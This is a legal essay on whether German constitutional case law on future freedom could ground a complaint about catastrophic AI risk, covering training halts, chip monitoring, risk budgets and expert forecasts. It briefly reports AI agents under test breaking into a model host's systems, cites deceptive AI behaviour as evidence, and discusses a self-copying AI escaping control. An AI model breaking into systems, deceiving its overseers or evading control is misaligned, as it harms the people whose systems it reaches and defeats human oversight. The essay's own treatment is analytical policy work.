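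Monitoring equipment is very close to the court's example of a transport system, because it takes years to develop and a ban on training takes away less freedom if monitoring already works. A court could accept this point without deciding how fast algorithms improve. It would still have to decide whether German law is responsible for the missing equipment, since a company or another country might develop it instead.

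### Released models and dependence on AI

A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but according to Barnett, anyone can then run it on a few. If the weights of a dangerous model became public, a rule on training would come too late, and the state would have to supervise everyone with enough hardware to run the model. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If the developer had shared the dangerous model's weights with only a few people, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but they could hardly verify that no other copies existed.

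Barnett thinks the irreversible step comes even before publication. During training, developers spread copies of a model over many chips and save intermediate versions, and someone inside the company could take one. A government could order the company to delete the model, but other governments would have no reliable way to check that it had. He therefore thinks that once a dangerous model exists, even if it is unpublished, the state would have to monitor at least how its developer uses chips.

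Developers can also train a new model with less compute by using a released model's answers as training data. Ho gives the early example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it learned from, for about 3% of the compute. This method helps developers catch up with an existing model, so it matters most once a dangerous model is already available to learn from.

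The models that companies have published so far do not prove the complainant's case. Barnett would let people keep using existing systems because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. A complainant would have to show that German law permits the release of a future model that is catastrophically dangerous, and Barnett concedes that nobody can reliably measure when a model becomes that dangerous. He concludes from this that governments should act early, but a court might conclude that the later restriction is not yet foreseeable.

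Dependence on AI is easier to observe but also easier to reverse. Investors are already paying for data centres because they expect AI to keep improving, and they would lose money if a state stopped the training of better models. Most users would lose much less, as long as their existing systems kept running. Dependence would make a late restriction far harsher if people depended on the dangerous model itself.

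Delay eventually makes restrictions useless rather than harsher. Barnett mentions a report by the research organisation RAND on how governments might respond to an AI system that copies itself from computer to computer. The options include destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and trying to shut down the global internet, but even these might fail.

If nothing could bring the system back under control, such measures would be disproportionate, and there would be no future restrictions for a complaint to challenge. The argument from future freedom therefore applies only while late action would still work but would restrict people's freedom far more than early action would have.

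### What late restrictions might look like

The most detailed published proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They also work at MIRI, and Barnett is one of them, so his paper does not independently confirm theirs. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. MIRI's draft agreement would stop such development, potentially for decades.

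The draft agreement would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, two models whose weights anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the agreement would have banned both runs. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and because the models trained at any given scale keep getting better. If the amount of training needed to reach a given ability fell tenfold a year, a limit that began at 10²⁶ would have to drop to 10²⁴ after two years to keep covering the same abilities. If it fell threefold a year, the limit would have to reach 10²⁴ after a little over four years.

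To find the chips, intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records with data on electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. The agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or helps people evade the controls, and officials would interview researchers to check compliance. Barnett adds that internet providers might have to look for data traffic suggesting that someone is training a model on many small computers at once.

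In Germany, such measures would restrict property rights and the choice of occupation. Searches and traffic monitoring could also affect the privacy of the home and of telecommunications. A research ban would be especially hard to justify because the Basic Law guarantees freedom of research without expressly allowing parliament to limit it. The state could therefore restrict research only to protect another constitutional interest, such as human life.

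The draft is better evidence of how harsh a halt would be than of how much harsher delay would make it. Scher and colleagues want governments to adopt it as soon as they are willing, but admit that even then it would impose costs on industry, forgo useful AI and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also say that chips become more likely to spread the longer governments wait. If chips did spread, the same inspections would affect many more people, and some would take place in private homes.

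A US government order of 12 June 2026 shows how abrupt a restriction can be. It used export controls to forbid the AI company Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company disabled both models for all customers. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown.

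Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the method had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find, though it had a commercial interest in playing the problem down. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), and the company planned to begin restoring access the next day.

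This order shows what happens when nobody has prepared a milder measure, though nothing suggests that years of delay caused it. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so an order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans. The company wants a statute that lets the government block unsafe models through a transparent procedure, which might have given customers some warning. The government could switch the models off, and end the order after less than three weeks, only because Anthropic had not published the weights.

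### What would compel the restrictions

On the narrow reading of the 2021 ruling, its protection of future freedom applies only if the constitution requires the later restrictions. Article 20a, which protects the natural foundations of life, required them for the climate. It might not require them for AI, because an AI catastrophe could kill people or destroy their institutions while leaving nature intact.

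That leaves the state's duty to protect life and health. The Federal Constitutional Court wrote in 2021 that this duty also covers future dangers, and applies even more strongly when irreversible processes are involved. If the government knew that an AI system was about to kill many people and did nothing, it would breach the duty even under the court's lenient review. So the constitution would probably require the state to take some action in an emergency.

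However, a complaint in 2026 would need a restriction that is already foreseeable, and a duty of protection lets parliament choose the means. Parliament could license developers, make them liable for damage, ban certain uses of AI or pay for better defences. As long as several of these might work, nobody can say that the constitution will force parliament to close data centres or forbid research.

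Delay might reduce the state's choice of means. In 1977, terrorists kidnapped the employers' leader Hanns Martin Schleyer, and his family asked the Federal Constitutional Court to order the government to meet the kidnappers' demands. The court refused, but it said that the state's choice can narrow to one particular means if nothing else would protect life effectively. A complainant could argue that a present law removes the milder options one by one until only a drastic ban remains, and that the duty of protection will then require the ban. This argument would be new, and the court would have to accept a prediction about which measures will still work years from now, in a field where it usually trusts parliament's predictions.

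The complainant would also lack a target like the Paris temperature limit. The court took that limit from the Climate Change Act and said that judges should not, in principle, derive numbers from the open wording of Article 20a. No German statute defines how much danger from AI the country will accept, or which abilities an AI system must never have.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it gives the developer additional duties. But developers may still train any number of such models. The threshold resembles the yearly emission amounts more than the temperature limit, since it regulates an activity without defining the result that the law must secure. It is also part of EU law, so it does not bind the German parliament in the way the court required in 2022.

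If Germany joined an agreement like MIRI's draft, the agreement would bind parliament to a limit it had accepted, making the comparison with the Paris Agreement much closer. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the draft's thresholds can change after it takes effect and at first only the United States and China would sit on its governing council.

Restrictions may also reach Germany without any German decision. In June 2026, German customers lost access to two models because of an American order. The Basic Law did not require that order, and no German statute contributed to it. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to lead any halt and to bring in reluctant countries, using sanctions if necessary. If Germany then restricted AI because its allies insisted, a complainant could hardly blame a German law from the 2020s.

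### Why later restrictions might be milder

Equipment for monitoring chips could improve with time. It exists mainly as prototypes, and Barnett says it must become robust enough to withstand attacks by states. If parliament imposed a halt before the equipment was ready, the halt would be harsher than one imposed a few years later. This is a good reason not to rush into a ban, but it doesn't justify doing nothing, because someone has to fund the equipment's development.

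Governments may also become more willing to cooperate. Barnett doubts that world leaders would accept intrusive inspections today, but thinks they might if they came to fear a catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other but still agreed to nuclear site inspections under the START treaties. A serious AI accident could change minds quickly, and job losses might turn voters against AI. But Barnett expects AI companies to gain influence and lobby against limits, and people may grow fond of AI assistants. Public consent would make a restriction easier to pass, but it would not make it less harsh for the people it affects.

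Early rules can also regulate the wrong thing. A threshold for training compute does not cover the capability that models gain by spending longer on each answer. The worked example assumes that the state must control the same ability forever, but an AI system that can break into today's hospital computers may be harmless once hospitals have better software. Parliament could then keep its threshold or even raise it.

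In 2021 the court acknowledged a related objection, that statutes adapt slowly and so can sometimes harm the protection of fundamental rights in fields where knowledge changes constantly. It rejected the objection for the climate because a statute was needed to make it possible to develop alternatives. The same answer would work for a law that registered chips, funded monitoring equipment and required tests before a developer released the weights of a very capable model. It would be much less convincing for a fixed limit on training, which could be out of date within a year.

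A complainant would therefore do better to object that Germany has not prepared milder measures than to demand an early ban, since the climate complainants won only on their objection that a plan was missing.

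## Answering the objection that AI risk is a gamble and not a budget

A tonne of CO2 stays in the atmosphere, so every tonne Germany permits now leaves one less for later. The German government could answer a complaint about AI by arguing that risky AI development is more like a bet and uses nothing up. Suppose a developer trains a model in 2027 with a 1% chance that people permanently lose control of it, and they keep control. The people of 2028 are then as free as they would have been without the model. They don't have a smaller budget to share, and the next model is as dangerous as it would have been anyway.

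If the bet goes badly, the argument from future freedom fails for another reason. People lose their freedom or their lives, but no working parliament is left to impose harsh restrictions on them, and the harm falls under the state's duty of protection. Winning the bet creates no burden, so neither outcome resembles the 2030s that the judges feared in the climate case, when a working state with an almost empty carbon budget would have to forbid people to drive.

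No court has ruled on this objection, so a complainant would have to build a reply from the climate order, an older decision about black holes, and research on catastrophic risk.

### The probability inside the carbon budget

The carbon budget also depends on a probability. The Advisory Council's 6.7 gigatonnes came from a global amount that gives a 67% chance of staying within 1.75°C. Even if every country kept to its share, the world would still have about a one in three chance of passing the limit. A parliament that insisted on a 90% chance would get a smaller budget from the same physics. Anyone calculating a budget in tonnes must first decide how much risk of failure to accept, and the Federal Constitutional Court used the figure even though it rested on such a choice.

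This reply shows that a court can work with a budget that contains a tolerated risk, but not that AI risk accumulates as CO2 does. Although scientists are unsure how strongly the climate responds to emissions, they have no doubt that each additional tonne warms it a little, so ten years of emissions will make the world warmer. By contrast, if ten years of gambles on AI all turn out well, the world may be no more dangerous than before.

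### Turning a risk ceiling into a budget

Parliament could create a budget by adopting a risk ceiling, the highest total probability of an irreversible catastrophe that it would accept over a stated period. Let h be the probability of catastrophe in a given year, if none has happened before, and q the ceiling. The chance of getting through the whole period is the product of the yearly chances, 1 − h, and it must be at least 1 − q. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition:

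- the sum of −ln(1 − h) over all years may not exceed −ln(1 − q)

The right-hand side is the budget, and a year with risk h uses −ln(1 − h) of it. For small risks this is almost equal to h, so a year with a 0.2% risk uses about 0.002.

Take a ceiling of 5% over 25 years. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, and nobody has proposed them as law.

- the whole budget: −ln(0.95) ≈ 0.0513
- an even split: 0.0513 ÷ 25 ≈ 0.00205, or about 0.2% a year
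- spent by five years at 0.8%: 5 × 0.00803 ≈ 0.0402
- left for the next 20 years: 0.0513 − 0.0402 ≈ 0.0111
- an even split of the rest: 0.0111 ÷ 20 ≈ 0.00056, or about 0.056% a year

After five careless years in which nothing went wrong, the state would have to hold the risk to about a quarter of what an even split would have allowed. The longer it waits, the less it has left:

| Years at 0.8% | Yearly risk allowed for the rest of the 25 years |
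|---|---|
| 0 | 0.205% |
| 3 | 0.124% |
| 5 | 0.056% |
| 6 | 0.016% |
| 7 | None, because the total already exceeds 5% |

This is a burden shift, since people in the later years face stricter rules because people in the earlier years faced lenient ones.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed something similar for all of humanity in *The Precipice* (2020). *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his call for "a strict risk budget over our entire future", which he describes as a "non-renewable resource". He is concerned with anything that would destroy humanity's long-term potential, including extinction and a dystopia from which nobody could recover.

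Ord's example starts with a risk of 1% per century. If it stayed there, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe would be about 90.5%. In the formula, the risks from an endless series of centuries would add up to only about 0.1. According to the post, a constant risk can also be acceptable if it is small enough. A yearly risk of 1 in 100 trillion would add up to only about 1% over a trillion years.

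Ord thinks the present risk is far higher. In an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he put it at one in six for this century and said that humanity could not survive many centuries like that. At one in six per century, the chance of getting through ten centuries is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%.

Ord's budget is a moral proposal that explains why the total risk matters, but it does not specify who should set the limit or what happens when a parliament exceeds it. It also gives a legislature little help in choosing the number, on which other sources differ enormously.

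*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper from 2000 about particle accelerators, starts from British rules on nuclear waste. These required the yearly risk of serious harm from a disposal site to stay below 1 in 100,000 for the people most exposed to it, and operators had to keep reducing it until it fell below 1 in a million. The paper takes this to mean that a yearly risk above 1 in a million of killing about five people is unacceptable. Expected deaths give a rough equivalent for the whole world, which had about six billion people at the time:

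- 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths ÷ 6 × 10⁹ people ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

The paper argues that the limit on the risk of killing everyone should be far lower still, because a society should be especially averse to losing everything. The even split of 0.2% a year in the example is about two trillion times 10⁻¹⁵.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks how much extinction risk a planner would accept in exchange for faster growth through AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) The answer depends heavily on one parameter, θ, which measures aversion to risk. A planner with θ above 1 accepts very little risk, however fast the economy grows, while one with θ at 1 or below accepts much more, and still more if growth speeds up. A calculation can't settle which value is right for a whole country, so parliament would have to choose.

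Many people seem to have a limit on how much AI risk they would accept. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes a 2026 survey on AI and national security in which 61% of respondents thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed the level at which they would stop pushing for American leadership in AI. But these private opinions about acceptable risk do not bind a legislature.

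A ceiling on AI risk would also be hard to enforce. In climate policy, officials can convert a temperature limit into tonnes of CO2 and count them. An AI regulator has no similar way to calculate how many hundredths of a percentage point a training run adds to that risk.

*CENTRY* (2026) tries to solve part of this problem with a mathematical model for monitoring AI risk continually against fixed budgets. It assumes that each round of regulation removes, on average, at least a share α of the excess over the budget. If the excess starts at V₀, it will stay below a tolerance η with a probability of at least 1 − δ after n rounds, where:

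- n ≥ 1 + ln(V₀ ÷ (η × δ)) ÷ (−ln(1 − α))

With invented values of V₀ = 1, η = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.2, that takes 36 rounds. Until then the formula gives no such assurance. That may be tolerable for repairable harm, but not for a catastrophe that can only happen once. The budgets in *CENTRY* also limit the level of risk at any one time, but a risk ceiling has to limit the total risk over time.

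### Why survivors could set a new ceiling

The bigger problem with a risk ceiling is that people who have survived the early years have no obvious reason to respect what remains of it. After five years at 0.8% a year, the parliament of 2031 could allow only 0.056% a year under the old ceiling. But the catastrophe would not have happened, and the risk taken in those years would no longer pose any danger. If parliament allowed 0.2% a year for the next 20 years, the total risk ahead would be about 4%, less than the 5% that everyone accepted in 2026. Members could reasonably ask why they should ruin an industry to make up for past risks that caused no harm.

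A parliament setting climate policy can't reason like this, because even if it chooses a weaker temperature limit, the CO2 from the 2020s is still in the air and warming the planet. A risk budget, however, is only an accounting record, and a later parliament can start a new one.

Survival is also slight evidence that the danger was smaller than people feared. If parliament had thought in 2026 that the yearly risk was equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%, five safe years would lower the probability of the higher figure from 50% to about 48%. This small change gives little reason to relax, but it counts in favour of a new ceiling rather than a stricter one.

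A risk budget therefore binds only if the law fixes it in advance. The 2021 order offers some help, because paragraph 192 requires the effects on later freedom to be proportionate "from the standpoint of today". In 2026, all of the risk still lies ahead. A plan to run a risk of 0.8% a year for five years and 0.2% a year for the next 20 has a total risk of about 7.7%, which breaks the 5% ceiling, even though the parliament of 2031 would find nothing wrong with its own part. A court judging the plan in 2026 would not have to wait to see how the first five years turned out.

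However, paragraph 192 only determines the date from which a court looks at the burdens. The limit itself came from the Climate Change Act, and no German statute sets a risk ceiling for AI. If parliament enacted one, it could probably raise that ceiling more easily than it can weaken the climate target, which Article 20a supports.

### Risks that accumulate

The objection is much weaker against an accumulating risk, one that depends in later years on what people did earlier, because a new ceiling doesn't change the risk a parliament inherits. Suppose the parliament of 2031 ignores the past and accepts a new total risk of 5% over the next 20 years, or about 0.26% a year. If earlier decisions left a yearly risk of 0.1%, parliament need not restrict anybody further. If they left a yearly risk of 0.5%, it has to cut the risk by about half.

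Copies of a dangerous model that nobody can recall would create such a risk, because someone could misuse them in any later year. AI chips that have spread to thousands of unknown owners would too. Like CO2, the copies and chips remain after a year in which nothing went wrong.

A danger with a hidden threshold also accumulates. Suppose people lose control of AI once it reaches a certain level of ability, but nobody knows which level, and the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of the next ten steps. The first step has a 1 in 10 chance of crossing it. After five safe steps, only five possible places remain, so the next step has a 1 in 5 chance. Each safe step uses up some of the safe distance, even though nothing has gone wrong. The comparison to a budget is only fair if people do not get better at controlling AI along the way, and many researchers are working on that.

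*The Economics of p(doom)* formally models accumulating risk. In one variant of the model, the chance of extinction at any moment is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the risk. If the factor were 0.01, each doubling would add about 0.7 percentage points to the yearly risk. People who inherited a richer economy run by AI would also inherit a higher risk, unless someone had found a way to reduce it. In another variant, the risk levels off at a maximum. Both curves are assumptions, so the model illustrates how risk could accumulate but does not prove that it does.

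Precautions can accumulate in the same way. Ord points out that better institutions and a better understanding of catastrophic risks make many later periods safer, so the risk could keep falling even with the same effort each century. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models this for a developer that can take computing power for safety work from its research or from its customers. When the developer takes more from its customers early on, instead of a constant share, the total probability of catastrophe falls by 0.53 to 8.54 percentage points, depending on the assumptions. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the model derives the value of safety work from a judgement that a 12-month pause would bring the probability down to 40%. But the finding that early safety work reduces total risk supports a complainant who argues that delay makes later years more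 dangerous.

Experts also seem to think that later risk depends on what happens first. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI progresses slowly until 2030, the median expert puts this at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050. If it progresses rapidly, the figures are 1% and 5%. Treating these medians as one person's forecast, the risk that remains between 2030 and 2050 is:

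- after slow progress: (1 − 0.08) ÷ 99.92 ≈ 0.9%
- after rapid progress: (5 − 1) ÷ 99 ≈ 4%

A world that gets through the 2020s safely still faces more than four times the risk if AI has advanced rapidly. The forecasters explained that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. But German law has little influence on how fast AI advances worldwide, so these figures support the idea of accumulating risk better than they support a complaint against a German statute.

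Some dangers are independent gambles. Before the first nuclear explosion, as Wiblin and colleagues recount, Manhattan Project scientists feared that the heat might set off a reaction that would burn off the oceans. They thought it unlikely and went ahead. After the test passed safely, nobody had to accept stricter rules because of the risk the scientists had taken. Someone suing to stop the test could have relied on the duty to protect life, but not on a loss of freedom in later years.

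A complainant in an AI case should therefore leave out the chance that some future training run goes wrong by itself and concentrate on what present law allows people to leave behind. This answers the gamble objection but does not by itself satisfy the condition the court set in 2022. If risk accumulates, earlier conduct makes later years worse, but that does not establish how much more risk a legislature can still allow.

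### The complaint about black holes

A complainant also has to prove that the danger exists. The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) dealt with this in a case about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that the research organisation CERN runs near Geneva. A German woman living in Zurich feared that its collisions would create tiny black holes that might grow and destroy the Earth, in the worst case in less than five years. Germany is a member of CERN, so she wanted the German government to press for lower collision energies until experiments had refuted the warning.

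Three judges refused to admit her complaint, but they set a strict standard for the state. The graver the possible harm to life or health, the less probable it has to be before the state must act. If many people could be severely harmed, a tendency towards that harm that someone recognises in advance is in principle enough to require action. Harm on an apocalyptic scale must be "practically excluded" as a possible result of a scientific project. If scientists discuss a comprehensible way it could happen, or experts cannot fully exclude one, the state has to take suitable precautions and, if it takes part in the dangerous activity itself, stop taking part.

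Beyond such reasonable doubts lies only residual risk, which everyone has to bear because no science can offer complete certainty.

The woman lost because she had not explained coherently how the catastrophe would happen. Some of her arguments relied on ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which by her own account nobody had published or even outlined. The few scientists who shared her fear claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, which depended on many uncertain assumptions. Most scientists ruled those assumptions out with good reason, since cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere, and neutron stars could not exist if tiny black holes could destroy them.

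The judges held that a complainant must give a coherent account even when the alleged harm is the destruction of the Earth. Otherwise anyone could stop a research project by inventing a catastrophe it might cause and demanding that the state disprove it. The March 2010 news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* quotes the court as referring to "overwhelming scientific opinion", though the German text of the order uses the slightly weaker word "predominant" (*überwiegend*). Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* reports that a later German ruling, citing CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008, again found a hazard impossible according to the state of science.

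The two decisions are consistent, although the court seems to have been more generous in the climate order. Paragraph 229 of that order obliges parliament to consider mere indications of serious or irreversible harm, provided they are "sufficiently reliable". But in both cases the court first asked whether the warning was sound, and only then allowed the gravity of the harm to make up for a lack of certainty. The climate complainants could support their warning with reports from the IPCC, the UN-backed climate panel, whereas the woman in Zurich had almost no evidence for hers.

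The CERN decision may be more useful than paragraph 229 to someone bringing a complaint about AI, even though the CERN complainant lost. Paragraph 229 rests on Article 20a and concerns scientific uncertainty about the environment, while the CERN judges relied on the right to life and physical integrity, which covers dangers from any source. The government would answer that the judges stated the strict standard while dismissing an inadmissible complaint. The judges also let the government choose between scientific opinions, provided that it had investigated the risk responsibly.

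The words "practically excluded" are also the closest thing German constitutional law has to a ceiling on the risk of an apocalyptic catastrophe. Taken literally, they would help a claim that the state must protect people from AI, but they would make the argument from future freedom harder, because a ceiling close to zero leaves almost no risk to share between the present and the future.

### Whether the AI warnings are sound enough

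The judges in the CERN case distinguished it from two earlier cases about nuclear power. Nobody in those cases denied that radioactivity can kill, and the only dispute was whether engineers could contain it. AI falls somewhere between CERN and nuclear power, since experts disagree about whether people could lose control of AI at all, but most do not rule it out.

Many people who build the most advanced AI systems take the danger seriously. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. At CERN, by contrast, most scientists who had studied the question thought the danger there impossible. The employees may have mixed motives, but a court could hardly dismiss their warning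 as the view of a few individuals.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, published a brief on the case, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). According to the brief, three conditions that researchers had long warned about were present together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

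A complainant could argue that this is the kind of recognisable tendency that the CERN judges required for severe harm to many people. The government could reply that people stopped the agents, and that the most immediate lesson was that someone had neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will keep control.

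The complainant needs positive evidence that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The lack of a guarantee against such harm proves little by itself, because the CERN judges refused to make the state disprove every warning. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the same panel, as saying when the report was released in July that science cannot currently give that guarantee. His statement sounds like the opposite of "practically excluded", but the complainant needs the positive evidence he also mentioned, such as deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

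This evidence is still patchy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews studies of the abilities that a loss of control would require. It assesses whether each test measures what it is meant to measure, covers the whole ability, and would give the same result outside the laboratory. The overall finding is "weak plausibility", which the government would quote, but the paper attributes this finding to immature tests and expressly not to a low risk.

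A weakly plausible warning probably passes the CERN coherence test, because researchers have published it, debated it and tried to test it. The Zurich complainant could claim none of this for her atto-quasar.

### Whether AI experts can replace the climate panel

In the climate case, the IPCC's reports showed that there was a danger and supplied the figures from which the Advisory Council calculated Germany's budget. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* could do the first of these. Over 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The experts had full discretion over the report's content, which makes it harder to dismiss as the work of governments or campaigners.

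It does not serve the second purpose, because its contributors give no agreed probability. They found that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control "varies greatly", and they call the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk unusually ambiguous.

Surveys and individual forecasts do contain numerical estimates of AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers of the audience at a Harvard event with those of 1,321 AI researchers in 2023. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports a senior Anthropic researcher's view. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked language models instead of people and analysed 241 of them.

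| Who gave the estimate | Outcome and period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Much the same, no date | Median about 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, slow progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% |
| The same experts, rapid progress | The same | Median 10% |
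| Toby Ord, 2020 | AI destroys humanity's long-term potential this century | 10% |
| Anthropic researcher, 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | Over 10% |
| Language models, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 10% |

Individual experts differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 10–20% (computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton) to 99.9% (researcher Roman Yampolskiy), and notes that others are close to zero. Many give no time period, and they do not all mean the same thing by catastrophe. The figures also depend on what each expert assumes about technical progress and institutions' responses.

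Several estimates in the table are 10%, but they do not independently confirm one another. Ord multiplied a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. The Anthropic researcher's estimate covered a single decade. Language models learn from what people have written, including these estimates, so the models' agreement may be mostly repetition. The middle 90% of the models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, far closer together than those of human experts, but a court should not mistake that for precision.

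Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support such percentages and that they only make a guess sound scientific. Her own article also shows how easily they change when repeated. She quotes the Anthropic researcher's figure for the next decade, then describes it as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030.

Her criticism is largely right. For natural disasters, Ord can point to a track record. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural extinction risk were 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long would be about two in a billion, so the natural risk must be much lower. Nobody can make this argument about advanced AI, because it is new.

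In the example of the 5% ceiling, whether a parliament obeyed the law would depend on which experts it believed. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's slow scenario, AI would use up about a fifth of the budget by 2050, and under the rapid scenario it would use up all of it. On the Anthropic researcher's estimate, assuming a constant yearly risk, the budget would be gone in less than five years. Even this comparison makes the estimates look more relevant to irreversible harm than they are, since a catastrophe that kills 10% of people might be reversible, and a permanent loss of control might kill nobody.

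Climate scientists disagree too, and the possible errors in the IPCC's carbon budget were almost as large as the budget itself. But Ord notes that the IPCC has narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity, the long-term warming from a doubling of CO2, to between 2.5°C and 4°C. The top of that range is only 1.6 times the bottom, whereas the individual AI estimates run from almost zero to near certainty, and nobody has shown that they are converging.

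Better methods could help. MIT Sloan describes a study from late 2025 in which experts assessed AI risks anonymously over three rounds, with a fixed five-year horizon. This limits the influence of individual interests and at least ensures that everyone is discussing the same period. But AI experts still lack the kind of measurements climate scientists have, and a careful procedure can't replace them.

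The government could also cite Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*. It describes a survey of more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, which found that the existential threat was not their main concern about AI. That is weak evidence against the danger, because someone can worry more about fraud or surveillance and still think a catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening. The team behind the survey also says the answers are not valuable as predictions.

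The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel's brief can therefore help show that a danger exists, but no current source gives a court an estimate of Germany's remaining risk budget. The 2022 condition requires at least a rough figure.

A complaint about future freedom also needs evidence that restrictions are coming, and the forecasters agree more closely on this. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert and median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good record of predictions) both see a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will block or limit the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert puts the chance at 75% by 2034. But these forecasts are about what governments will choose to do, while the narrow reading of the climate ruling concerns what the Basic Law will force the German state to do.

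## Arguing from the right to vote when political choices are foreclosed

To use the climate ruling's argument, a complainant must show that the Basic Law will later force the state to restrict freedom, which a complainant in an AI case can hardly do. Complainants who argue from the right to vote would not have to show this. They would argue that people still elect a parliament, but that it can no longer decide something important.

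The climate order gives this argument limited support. In paragraph 122, where the Federal Constitutional Court called it possible that fundamental rights protect future freedom, it cited four of its earlier rulings on the euro crisis, though only for comparison. Those rulings come from the court's Second Senate, a separate group of eight judges, and concern Article 38 of the Basic Law, which gives citizens the right to elect the Bundestag. They are settled law, and they protect the choices of later parliaments without requiring a finite budget like the carbon budget in the climate case.

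### The euro rulings

In May 2010, when Greece was close to insolvency, the Bundestag authorised guarantees of up to €22.4 billion for loans to Greece and up to €147.6 billion for a temporary European rescue fund. Five professors and the politician Peter Gauweiler complained that the guarantees would leave later parliaments without a real say over the budget.

Voters cannot normally ask the court to review what a majority has decided. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 September 2011* (2011) explains that the right to vote exists to make democratic decisions possible, not to monitor their content. It allows an exception when parliament gives away so much power that electing it becomes pointless. There must be a clear danger that the powers of "the present or future Bundestag" will erode so far, "legally or de facto", that it can no longer represent the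 will of the people.

The Bundestag must therefore permanently remain "the master of its decisions" on revenue and spending. It may not, even by statute, submit to a financial mechanism that could create incalculable burdens without its prior consent. Nor may it approve an automatic and unlimited guarantee that it can no longer control once the guarantee is triggered. The size of a guarantee matters only if paying out would mean that, for an appreciable period, the Bundestag's control of the budget "was not merely restricted but effectively failed".

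The guarantees of 2010 were well below that limit, although they totaled €170 billion, more than half of the annual federal budget. Parliament thought it could cover even a total loss through higher revenue, spending cuts and long-term bonds, and the judges accepted this. They said they would intervene only against manifest violations and would respect parliament's estimate of how likely it was that Germany would have to pay.

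The Federal Constitutional Court's *2 BvR 1390/12* (2012) dealt with the European Stability Mechanism, which is a permanent rescue fund, and a fiscal treaty that limits government deficits. The passage that would most help a complainant in an AI case concerns parliament's power to bind itself. Parliament decides how far to commit itself for the future, but the court must ensure that later majorities can reassess the law and that "an irreversible legal prejudice to future generations is avoided".

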